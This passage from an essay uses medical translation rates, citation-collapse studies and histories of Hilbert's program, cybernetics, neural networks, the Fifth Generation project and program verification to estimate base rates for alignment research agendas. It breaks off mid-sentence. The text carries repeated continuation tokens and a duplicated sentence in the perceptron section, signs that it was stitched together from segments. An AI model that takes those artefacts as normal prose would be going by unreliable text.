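Most of the losses came at the first step, before any decisive test. Of the discoveries that were lost, 74 never reached a randomized trial, and only 8 reached one without getting a favorable result. In the terms used here, far more of these discoveries seem to have dissolved than were refuted. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, suggests that "gradual fossilization" may be more common than documented refutation because researchers like to refute new claims but see little point in contradicting old ones that outsiders already ignore. Meehl had the same impression of psychology.

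The licensing rate is 5 in 101, or about 5%, but with so few successes the underlying rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also looked for signs that a discovery would progress. The strongest was having an author from industry on the original article, which was associated with clinical testing coming about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may speed up testing, or they may choose discoveries that are already close to use.

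The eightfold figure measures how fast discoveries reach human testing, so a forecaster should not treat it as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 20% of discoveries without an industry author reach testing within some period, leaving 80% untested. If an industry author makes testing eight times as likely at every moment, the untested share falls to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so about 83% reach testing, roughly four times the original 20%. A discovery can also reach testing and still fail, and five licensed discoveries are too few to show whether industry authors improve the odds of a license.

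The other sign was delay, since discoveries with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. There are exceptions. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) traced therapies from their first animal experiment. Those that reached a human study typically took 5 years, but one took 44 and would have looked abandoned for most of that time, as a dormant research program would.

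For a second count, Ineichen and colleagues took therapies from published reviews of animal research and kept the 281 first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% regulatory approval. The match with the earlier 5% is partly luck, since the two groups started from different points and approval rates varied widely between diseases. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for stroke and other circulatory diseases, and only about 1% of those were approved. The rate for all other diseases combined works out to about 10%.

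Some failed treatments turn out to be useful for something else, though it's easy to overstate how often. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 rodent studies of acute injury, lists regulatory outcomes for 83 drugs that had progressed to human trials. Only 3 were new drugs that won approval for the injury in question, while 29 had approval for a different condition. Not all of the 29 were failed treatments that later found another use, because they include statins, which doctors already prescribed for cholesterol, and the antibiotic minocycline. In such cases the injury researchers were testing an existing drug that had been approved independently of their work.

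### Success rates in clinical trials

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, even after years of laboratory work. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathers published estimates going back to 1963 and finds that between about 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials never reached the market. The failure rate peaked in the 2000s and 2010s. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that oppose animal experiments or for companies that sell alternatives to them. This is a reason to be cautious about their explanation, which puts much of the blame on animal testing. There is less reason to doubt the failure rates, which come from other people's studies.

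Trials come in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for the first good evidence that the drug helps patients, and Phase III usually compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a larger group. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an industry analysis of the years 2014 to 2023, puts the pass rates at 47%, 28% and 55%. Regulators then approve 92% of the drugs that companies submit. Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market:

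0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067, or 6.7%

### How 80% and 5% can both be right

An invented example shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 promising ideas and 50 succeed. Someone who follows all 1,000 will report a success rate of 5%. A century later, an editor compiles a dictionary that includes 40 of the successes, because readers still need them, and 10 of the failures, because they are historically famous. A philosopher who samples the dictionary's 50 entries will find that scientists accept 80% of them. The 5% measures how often a promising idea succeeds, while the 80% measures how often an idea with a dictionary entry turns out to be a success.

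The two counts also define success differently. Mizrahi asked whether scientists still believe that something exists, while the medical researchers asked whether a discovery had become a treatment. Many of the 96 discoveries that had not led to a licensed treatment may have been sound biology. A few may have needed more time, since the slowest approved therapy that Ineichen and colleagues found took 34 years.

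A young alignment agenda is much more like the 101 discoveries. Its founders have promised that their work will be useful, but nobody knows yet whether it will be. Choosing it because it looks promising today is like choosing an article from 1980 because its authors expected a cure. A forecaster could start from 80% only if they already knew that the agenda would earn a place in the reference books.

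The 5% figure needs adjusting, though, and the adjustments are a matter of judgment. A hopeful claim in a journal article takes only a sentence to make, whereas an agenda that several research groups have pursued for years has already passed a kind of test. AI developers can also adopt a method without a license or a decade of trials. Both considerations suggest a starting point above 5%. But the therapies that Ineichen and colleagues followed had also attracted enough research to review, and their approval rate was no better. The rate among the 101 discoveries would also fall to 1% if "confirmed" required a method to be in wide use for its original purpose.

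### Tests on the real task

The drug figures also show how much a forecaster can learn from different kinds of test. About 14% of the drugs that enter Phase II are eventually approved, and all of these must pass Phase II. About 16% of the rest also pass Phase II but fail later. Passing is therefore about six times as common among drugs that are eventually approved, a likelihood ratio of 6.2. The same calculation works for the other phases.

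| Test | Chance of approval before the test | Chance after passing | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 6.7% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Phase II (first evidence of benefit) | 14% | 51% | 6.2 |
| Phase III (larger comparison) | 51% | 92% | 11 |

A pass is stronger evidence when the test is closer to the drug's intended use. Licensing rules inflate these ratios, because regulators rarely approve a drug that has failed Phase III. Nobody has measured the ratios for alignment research, but they are probably lower, because an AI company is free to adopt a method that has failed every test.

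Methods tend to look better on a substitute for the real task than on the task itself. Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of 37 stroke treatments whose benefits shrank from animal studies to early human trials and again in Phase III. They also cite a cancer therapy that shrank 80% to 100% of tumors in animals and at most 24% in people. Animal results still have some value, since Ineichen and colleagues found 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in clinical studies. But a treatment can do some good in both and still help patients too little to justify using it.

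Passing a test on the real task can also be weak evidence. Ioannidis considers a treatment with prior odds of 1 to 10 and a small trial that would detect a real effect only 20% of the time. A useless treatment would pass such a trial 5% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 (20% divided by 5%). That raises the odds to 4 to 10, which is still less than a 30% chance that the treatment works. Passing a trial large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time would have a likelihood ratio of 16 and raise the chance to about 62%. Weak trials may help explain why 19 of the 101 discoveries had a favorable trial but only 5 had a license.

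For an alignment agenda, experiments on small models or artificial puzzles are roughly equivalent to animal studies. The signal to look for is a large test that compares the agenda's method with a simpler one on the agenda's intended task. A method can work and still be pointless if a simpler one works just as well, just as a licensed drug can go mostly unused.

Going many years without such a test also counts against an agenda, since most of the 101 discoveries never reached a randomized trial. The cutoff of 10 to 12 years comes from medicine, where a single trial can take years. Researchers can often test software in weeks, so a lack of tests should probably worry a forecaster sooner when the agenda is in alignment.

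## What publication and citation records show about fields that collapse

Few research programs face a test as decisive as a drug trial, but nearly all produce papers that other papers cite. Researchers can use these citations to follow thousands of fields at once and identify which ones suddenly lost attention. In one study of biomedicine, collapse was more common in fields whose citations came mostly from close colleagues.

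### Cardiac stem cells and cancer immunotherapy

*Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) compares the citation records of two biomedical papers. In the first, published in 2002, the heart researcher Piero Anversa and colleagues reported evidence that the heart contains its own stem cells, which suggested that doctors might one day regrow muscle after a heart attack. In the second, published in 2000, a team that included the immunologist Tasuku Honjo described a natural brake on the immune system, with implications for treating cancer. After five years the stem cell paper had about 490 citations and the immunotherapy paper about 290, so a forecast based on citation counts would have favored stem cells. By the end of 2019, the stem cell paper had 887 citations and the immunotherapy paper had 2,469.

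The sources of the citations were more informative. Over time, the immunotherapy paper drew citations from teams with weaker links to its authors and from more distant topics. The stem cell paper's citations showed no such trend. Anversa's group was very influential in its own area, with seats on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on grant review panels, but researchers outside the group could not reproduce its results. In 2018, the year Honjo shared a Nobel Prize, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 of the group's papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

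Kang and colleagues chose both cases knowing how they had turned out, and few failed fields involve misconduct on this scale. Their analysis of 28,504 subfields of biomedicine is better evidence.

### How the study measured spread and collapse

Kang and colleagues built each subfield around one paper that an elite American life scientist published between 1970 and 2002. They added the papers that PubMed, a large database of medical research, lists as similar, and followed the group through 2019. The typical subfield had about 100 papers by then, closer in size to an alignment agenda than to a discipline. The sample leaves out subfields that no leading scientist worked in, so it probably includes too few ideas that died in obscurity.

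To measure distance, the team trained a neural network to give every paper a position in two imaginary spaces. In the social space, two papers are close together if the same people wrote them or if their authors share collaborators. In the scientific space, they are close if they have the same or related subject terms. Each position is a list of 100 numbers, which works like a direction, and the distance between two papers depends on the angle between their directions:

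distance = 1 − cos(angle)

Papers that point the same way are at distance 0, and papers at right angles are at distance 1. A subfield's social spread in a given year is the average social distance between its papers and the papers that cited them in that year or the year before. Its scientific spread is the same average, calculated from distances in the scientific space. Both tend to grow over time, so the study compares each subfield with others of the same age in the same year.

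A collapse is a drop in citations that is extreme by the subfield's own standards. For every subfield and year, Kang and colleagues calculated

z = (two-year change in yearly citations − the subfield's average two-year change) ÷ standard deviation of those changes

The standard deviation measures how much the changes vary. Suppose a subfield's yearly citations rise by 10 on average over two years, with a standard deviation of 20. If they fall by 50, z is (−50 − 10) ÷ 20, or −3.

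The team pooled the z values of all the subfields and counted the lowest 0.5% as collapses if the subfield's later changes also averaged below its norm. This cutoff, a z of −2.64, gave 4,480 collapsed subfields, 15.7% of the total. Stricter cutoffs at the lowest 0.25% and 0.1% gave 2,297 (8.1%) and 918 (3.2%). The subfield with a z of −3 would count as collapsed under the first two cutoffs but not the third.

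These percentages are not natural base rates, because the cutoffs are percentiles. Even if every field in biomedicine were healthy, 0.5% of the values would fall below the first cutoff. The definition also misses slow declines. "Level of aspiration", the psychological theory that Meehl watched fade over several decades, might never have had a year bad enough to meet the definition.

### How strongly low spread predicts collapse

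The main model estimates the risk that a subfield will collapse in a given year if it has not done so already. In simplified form:

log odds of collapse this year = other factors − 0.277 × social spread − 0.204 × scientific spread

Both kinds of spread are measured in the year before and expressed in standard deviations. The other factors include the subfield's age, size, growth and past citations. A drop in social spread from one standard deviation above average to one below multiplies the odds of collapse by e^(2 × 0.277), or 1.74. This 74% increase is the study's main result, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 111%. The same drop in scientific spread raises the odds by 50%.

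The 74% increase applies to the odds of collapse in a single year, among subfields that are otherwise alike. Multiplying the overall collapse rate of 15.7% by 1.74 to conclude that 27% of poorly spread subfields collapse would therefore be a mistake. If a subfield has a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year, 74% higher odds raise the chance to about 0.87%. Over 20 years, the total risk rises from 9.5% to 16%, but only if the spread stays low the whole time.

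Kang and colleagues also give unadjusted Kaplan–Meier survival figures for the tenth of subfields with the widest social spread, the tenth with the narrowest, and the rest. The last column below shows the likelihood ratios these figures imply.

| Social spread | Collapsed by age 20 | Share of all collapsed subfields | Share of all other subfields | Likelihood ratio for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
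| Widest tenth | 9.1% | 6% | 11% | 0.6 |
| Middle | 13.7% | 78% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Narrowest tenth | 22.5% | 16% | 9% | 1.8 |

These ratios are approximate because a subfield can move from one group to another as it ages. They suggest that narrow spread is a modest warning sign. It raises the chance of collapse by age 20 from about 14% to 22.5% for the narrowest subfields.

Even this may be too high. In a preprint with the same title, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the result depends on how they drew the subfields' boundaries. When they redrew them by subject terms, the increase in the odds of collapse associated with low social spread fell from 74% to 27%, while the increase for low scientific spread rose from 50% to 68%. When they assigned each paper to only one subfield, the increases were 39% for social spread and 44% for scientific spread. Both kinds of low spread were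 associated with collapse in every version, but the published conclusion that social spread matters more than scientific spread depends on the boundaries.

### Star scientists, late entrants and continuing grants

Kang and colleagues found that subfields that relied heavily on star scientists were more likely to collapse. They estimate the chance at about 13% when stars had written almost none of the papers and 22% when they had written half. They suggest that a star's early findings attract more attention than the evidence justifies. Dependence on a few famous people may also be one reason a subfield's ideas fail to spread, so a forecaster should not count the two as independent signs of collapse.

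Researchers who were active in a subfield in the two years before it collapsed published about three fewer papers over the next five years than those who had entered earlier, and nearly five fewer over ten years. Kang and colleagues suggest that the collapse may have hurt the latecomers' careers, but they did not make the same comparison in subfields that survived. Early entrants may publish more there too, perhaps because they are more senior.

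Funders were slow to stop supporting collapsing subfields. New grants peaked about seven years before a collapse, on average, and then declined. At that rate, they would have stopped within three years of the collapse, but 83% of collapsed subfields had papers that acknowledged new grants afterward, with a median of six grants. The preprint's stricter count, which assigns each paper to only one subfield, reduces this to 68% and a median of two. Publication time probably explains some of the delay, since a funder may award a grant years before the first paper acknowledges it. Either way, continued funding is weak evidence that a field is healthy. A fall in new grants may be a better sign of trouble, though the study does not show how often grants also fell in subfields that never collapsed.

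### The rise-and-fall curve

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a shape that all fields have in common. They used about 1.5 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other subjects post their work. Authors label each paper with one or more of 175 fields. For each field, Singh and colleagues calculated its share of all the papers posted each year and fitted a standard curve called the Gumbel distribution:

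G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−(t − α)/β) × e^(−e^(−(t − α)/β))

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year of the peak, and β sets how wide the curve is. The curve rises quickly and falls slowly. If a field peaks in year 10 and β is 5 years, its share in year 5 is about half of its peak share, compared with 69% in year 15 and 32% in year 20.

The curve passed a statistical test of fit in 66 of 72 fields, or 92%. This sounds like strong evidence that fields rise and fall in a regular way, but Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept only those that met three conditions:

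- the field had at least ten years of activity;
- its share had a single peak;
- the peak came at least three years after the data began and three years before they ended.

The third condition removes every field that was still growing in 2018, and the second removes fields that declined and then recovered, including dormant programs that people revived. These conditions make sense for studying the shape of a decline, but the study can't be used to estimate how often fields decline, because it drops most of those that didn't. Ideas that were abandoned early are also missing because they never had an arXiv label. The site's administrators create a new label only after considering things like the size of the community.

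A field's share of arXiv papers can fall without the field doing less research. The number of papers on arXiv doubled about every six years, so a field could lose half its share in six years and still publish as many papers as before.

Physics topics show the same selection problem. Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, found that many topics rose within a few years and then faded over decades. The topics that fit their curve tended to have few applications. Topics that became important to industry or basic research, such as silicon and lasers, grew as fast as physics as a whole, or faster. A curve fitted only to topics that faded may mostly describe the less useful ones.

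Singh and colleagues also divided each field's life into five stages, from creation to late decay. Papers averaged about 2 authors in the first stage and 4.5 in the last. Early authors worked in about 17 fields over their careers, compared with 8 for late authors, and early papers combined more distant subjects. Citations per paper were highest before the field reached its peak.

Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with a field's stage. Teams grew in many areas over the same decades. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021. Growing teams alone are therefore not enough to conclude that an agenda is in decline. The career data cover only authors with an ORCID, a personal identifier introduced in 2012. Anyone who has one and also posted a paper in the 1990s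 must have had a long career, which may be why the early authors seem so prolific.

Another possible sign of collapse is a loosely connected vocabulary. *The Reconstruction of Science Phylogeny* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2009) grouped terms that often appear together in biomedical papers and traced how the groups changed from 1987 to 2007. Terms in groups that disappeared tended to be less closely linked than terms in established groups. But new groups that went on to have successors were almost as loosely linked as new groups that vanished at once, so this sign is of little use for judging a young field.

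### Predicting growth and decline in machine learning

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether early signs predict which topics will grow rapidly at five leading AI conferences. They flagged a topic if it was new, had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, had appeared at three or more of the conferences, and was neither tiny nor already large. They set these thresholds with data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics had at least tripled their yearly paper count by 2025.

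The four criteria had flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled (63%) and 52 of the 193 that did not (27%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, which raises a flagged topic's chance of tripling from 13.5% to 27%. This ratio is for all four criteria combined, so it does not show how much spread across conferences contributed.

Tripling also partly reflected the growth of the conferences, which accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic that tripled over those years increased its share by only about a third. The test did not flag interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because it was too old to count as new. The narrower label "mechanistic interpretability" met all four criteria in 2025, when it had 100 papers, up from 27 the year before. Khanbayov and Kurban think it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, though only about a quarter of flagged topics tripled in their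 own test.

The share of topics that shrink depends heavily on the period. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tracked PubMed topics over three-year periods and found that 9.4% shrank by 30% or more, while 1.4% tripled and reached at least 100 papers a year. The share that shrank was 3.6% for topics chosen in 2017 and 15.8% for those chosen in 2022. Gracia, who works for a company with a tool for spotting new topics, has also sealed several lists of topics that the tool predicts will grow, which can't be scored until 2029.

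### Attention, truth and usefulness

All of these studies measure attention. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for forecasting AI research, also uses citations this way and calls them an imperfect proxy for scientific impact. Scientists may stop citing a claim because it is false, because it has become common knowledge, or because a newer topic is easier to get funded.

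A label can also disappear while the idea behind it succeeds, so in a count of papers, absorbed programs look the same as dissolved ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted 150 AI topics by their share of papers from 1990 to 2021 and found 45 rising, 71 stable and 34 declining. One of the declining topics was the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network that was the most popular topic in the early 1990s and a forerunner of the deep networks behind modern AI. *BackTrend* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which two ways of training networks on unlabeled data became popular with researchers working on one type of network and then spread to a newer type. The number of papers about them under the old heading collapsed in 2024.

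Kang and colleagues did not check whether the collapsed subfields' claims were false. The loss of confidence in cardiac stem cells also hurt researchers who had used sound methods and found reproducible effects. The study reports a weak link between attention and usefulness. It scored each subfield on how likely its papers were to influence clinical studies, and matched collapsed subfields with similar ones that had survived. In this matched group, where about half had collapsed, the estimated chance of collapse falls from 53% at the lowest possible score to 40% at the highest.

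### Spread beyond the founding group

The signal for alignment agendas is whether people with no ties to the founders take up the work. This plausibly matters because members of a close group often share assumptions, methods and equipment, so they can all make the same mistake. Outsiders are more likely to notice that a result fails under other conditions.

A forecaster could list the papers that use or test an agenda's method and calculate the share whose authors have never written with the founders or their frequent collaborators. Kang and colleagues measure social distance only by shared authorship, but alignment is a small field, so it makes sense to look for other ties too, such as a common employer or funder. An attempt to reproduce a result should count for more than a passing citation.

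Forecasters should compare an agenda's record with those of agendas of about the same age and period. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) found that new ideas now spread less widely beyond their home fields than they did four decades ago, and that work with more technical language spreads least. An agenda with its own vocabulary may therefore spread little beyond its own field because outsiders find it hard to read, whether or not it is sound.

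The measured likelihood ratio for a sudden loss of attention is about 1.8 when spread is very narrow and 0.6 when it is very wide. None of these studies measured a ratio for whether a program's central claim holds up or its method gets used, so any ratio applied to an agenda's success is a judgment, and it should probably be close to 1. Kang and colleagues add that small, close groups may be essential for starting risky projects, so narrow spread is weak evidence in an agenda's first few years. Narrow spread is more worrying when citations rise quickly and keep coming from the same people, as happened with cardiac stem cells.

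## Case histories of five research programs in computing and mathematics

Citation data can show that people left a field, but not why they left or whether they were right to. Histories of single programs sometimes show both. Each of the five programs below resembles an alignment agenda in some way, because its founders wanted to build intelligent machines, understand them, or prove that a formal system or a program was sound.

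### Hilbert's program

In the early 1900s mathematicians found that set theory led to contradictions. David Hilbert proposed a remedy in 1921. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics as a formal system, in which a proof is a string of symbols that obeys fixed rules. They would then prove that no such string could end in a contradiction like 0 = 1. So that even Hilbert's critics would accept this proof of consistency, it had to use only "finitary" reasoning, which deals with concrete objects such as rows of strokes and never assumes a completed infinity. Hilbert set no deadline but expected to settle the foundations of mathematics for good.

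Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, explains the method with its simplest case. Suppose a proof of 0 = 1 mentions an unspecified number, "a number with property A, if there is one". We first replace this number with 0 everywhere. If this makes one of the proof's assumptions false, then some particular number, say 7, has the property and 0 does not. We then use 7 instead, and all the assumptions become true statements about particular numbers. Valid steps from true statements cannot lead to 0 = 1, so the supposed proof cannot exist. The method becomes much harder when one unspecified number depends on another.

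For nine years the program seemed to be making progress. In 1924 Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann produced a consistency proof for a version of analysis, the mathematics of the real numbers. The proof contained an error, but John von Neumann soon gave a correct proof for a weaker system, and Ackermann devised a new method. In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress in Bologna that the consistency of number theory was established and that a proof for analysis needed only one more elementary theorem.

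Kurt Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of analysis when he found the result that ended Hilbert's program in its original form. In September 1930 he announced that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Von Neumann was in the audience and soon worked out that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, a corollary Gödel had already found independently. Every finitary method that Hilbert's group had used seemed to fit inside the systems they were studying, so a finitary proof of consistency could be rewritten inside the system, which the corollary rules out. Von Neumann then found a counterexample to Ackermann's new method.

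The people closest to the work understood Gödel's result within months, although Gödel at first left open the possibility that some finitary methods could not be expressed in any such system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, nearly everyone agreed by about 1934 that the known finitary methods all fit inside ordinary arithmetic, though a few philosophers still defend versions of the program. The refutation came 9 years after the program's launch, and the consensus came after about 13.

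Even so, the program led to lasting results. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used a principle that goes somewhat beyond finitary reasoning to prove that arithmetic is consistent, and proof theory grew from that work. Hilbert had also asked for a procedure to decide every mathematical question, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that none exists.

An outsider would have seen few warning signs in the first nine years. Ackermann's proofs kept needing repair, but so do many proofs that turn out to be fixable. The steady supply of partial results was misleading, because each result covered a system too weak to contain the real difficulty.

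### Cybernetics

Unlike Hilbert's program, cybernetics never made a claim precise enough for a theorem to refute. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, set out its aims in a 1948 book. He wanted a single theory of control and communication for both machines and living organisms. One such machine is the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed steady by feeding changes in speed back to the mechanism that controls it.

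By the early 1950s, people hoped that cybernetics would solve problems in fields as different as control hardware, urban planning and economics, according to Technology and Society's review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment*. By the late 1960s it was clear that no unified science would emerge. The program lasted about twenty years, and no experiment decided its fate.

Cybernetics is a very clear case of a research program being absorbed into other fields. Control engineers went on using feedback, and neuroscientists went on studying the brain as a processor of information. The search for intelligent machines split during the 1950s into neural networks, which imitate the brain, and symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. The AI researcher Seymour Papert later called them two daughter sciences of cybernetics in *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert).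 The name "cybernetics" gave way to "information", which had become the fashionable word.

Kline's reviewers partly blame the breadth of cybernetics for its failure to hold together. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes cybernetics as five things at once, including a field of study, a worldview and a fad. In its first ten years this breadth would have looked like a strength, since researchers in many unrelated fields were using the ideas. Kang and colleagues found that biomedical subfields that spread widely were less likely to collapse, but cybernetics spread widely and still did not hold together. A forecaster who relied on spread would have correctly expected the ideas to last but wrongly expected the program to last with them. The enthusiasts of the 1950s made the same mistake, while researchers who left for narrower fields judged the prospects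 better.

### Neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, loosely modeled on brain cells. It learns by changing its weights, which are the strengths of the connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the best-known early network, the perceptron. In July 1958 the US Navy's research office announced that it was paying for the project, and Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron to reporters. After 30 or 40 examples, it had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and it answered correctly 97 times out of 100.

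*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted, without giving dates, that later perceptrons would recognize people and translate speech instantly. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the demonstration had shown little. The perceptron judged images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have distinguished triangles from squares if the shapes were about the same size and appeared at random on the left or right.

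Rosenblatt did have a real theorem. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights will learn any classification that some setting of its weights can produce. Unfortunately, no setting can produce certain very simple classifications. Take a perceptron with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, which fires when

ax + by > t

A perceptron with inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, fires when ax + by > t, where a and b are weights and t is a threshold. Suppose it should compute "exclusive or", firing when exactly one input is 1. Firing for x alone requires a > t, and firing for y alone requires b > t, so a + b > 2t. Not firing when both inputs are 0 requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t. Therefore a + b > t, and the perceptron also fires when both inputs are 1, which violates the rule.

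An extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem, because one of the new units can detect that both inputs are on and keep the output off. But researchers had no reliable way to train the extra layer, because when the output was wrong, they could not tell which inner weights to change.

Neural network researchers knew this long before their critics published it. A 1961 review used the exclusive-or function to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed the training of deeper networks among its unsolved problems and called telling a figure from its background one of the "most baffling impediments". Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked on multilayer training for years. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and the group gave up around 1965 or 1966. At about the same time, the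 third main American group, at the Stanford Research Institute, switched to symbolic AI and began building a robot.

Engineers also applied Widrow's training rule for single-layer networks to antennas that tune out interference, to modems, and to removing echoes from long-distance telephone calls. The rule became part of telecommunications while the rest of the program declined.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both symbolic AI researchers, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They proved that single-layer perceptrons have severe limits, but offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about deeper networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was mostly unexplored, but most of the field took the book as proof that the whole approach was a dead end. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, partly because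 he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting research money.

Research funding was getting scarcer anyway. The military research agency DARPA, which by one estimate provided about 75% of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974, had chosen to fund symbolic AI. A 1970 rule also limited Pentagon research to projects with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt had lost nearly all his grants by the time he died in a boating accident in 1971.

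Olazaran, a sociologist, argues that people credit the winners of a controversy with technical superiority afterward, but that this superiority is not why they win. His evidence also fits the simpler explanation that people left because they could not train multilayer networks. It does show convincingly that the decline began several years before *Perceptrons* and that the book's theorems did not justify the conclusion readers drew from it. Some of the evidence comes from interviews in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and both sides had reasons to remember their old opinions selectively.

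A few researchers kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, mostly in ways closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI. The revival came in 1986, seventeen years after *Perceptrons*, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the missing training method. It measures the error in the network's output, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Others had proposed the idea earlier but met resistance within AI.

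By 1989 the new International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members. A DARPA study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million program, and the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. A deputy director admitted that this was a gamble. Small networks performed modestly on small problems, and no theory supported the agency's bet that large networks would perform well on large ones.

The bet was right, but about two decades early. Backpropagation worked for some practical tasks, such as handwriting recognition (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*), but enthusiasm faded again. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* attributes the decline to a 1988 critique by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince. The critique can't be the whole explanation, since funding agencies and new journals were still entering the field in 1989 and 1990.

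In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million parameters in a leading image recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* acknowledges that backpropagation had disappointed its advocates in the 1980s. Neural networks have since become the basis of nearly all leading AI systems, and they now recognize people and translate speech, as predicted at Rosenblatt's press conference 54 years before the contest.

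### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

While neural networks were out of favor, symbolic AI produced its first commercial success, expert systems. An expert system applies rules that its builders get from human specialists, such as which combination of symptoms points to which infection. The first ones, from the mid-1960s and 1970s, worked on problems in chemistry and medicine, and by the early 1980s companies were paying for expert systems.

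Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry decided to design a new kind of computer around this approach. In its Fifth Generation project, many processors working in parallel would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. Unlike the other programs here, the project had a schedule. It called for machines within about ten years that could perform up to a billion logical inferences per second, converse in ordinary language and translate documents. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

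The announcement alarmed Western governments and companies. Some commentators warned that only one country's computer industry would survive. Research budgets rose in response. A trade newspaper that Olazaran quotes put DARPA's spending on AI at $500 million over ten years.

The engineers delivered prototype parallel computers, with programming languages and an operating system, but not machines that could converse or translate freely. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers had reason to buy special hardware for logic. The project ended on schedule after ten years, and in 1992 the ministry offered its software free to anyone. Expert systems fell out of fashion at about the same time, though companies still use the same kind of rules in ordinary business software, mostly under other names.

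Skeptics identified the main weakness as early as 1983. Human-like understanding needed basic scientific advances, and engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were unlikely to make them. The budget did not reveal this problem, because the government's long commitment reflected what officials had hoped for in 1982 and gave little information about how the work was going. A better sign came near the end, when observers expected Japan's next computing program to include neural networks, the approach that symbolic AI had supposedly beaten.

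### Program verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. For a sorting program, the specification might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 showed how to write such proofs. Hoare hoped that people could eventually prove the program, the compiler (which translates it for the machine) and the hardware correct, leaving only electronic faults to worry about.

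About ten years later, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that this would not happen. The 1977 version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* called verification "bound to fail in its primary purpose". They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem largely because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result in their own work, and that hardly anyone would do this for thousands of tedious lines of proof about a payroll program. The better-known 1979 version made a milder prediction, that verification would never be as central to computing as proof is to mathematics. It added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications.

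Their argument persuaded some of the people who might have paid for verification. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a company in Philadelphia, thanked the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* for explaining why he should not seek proofs that his programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on it, he credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it attacked only the most naive advocates of verification, of whom he says there were unfortunately quite a few. The dispute has lasted. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that a colleague of the editor of a book of classic computer science papers accused their paper of polemical overreach.

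As a practical forecast, the attack held up for about 25 years. Then two substantial systems appeared, whose costs *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives:

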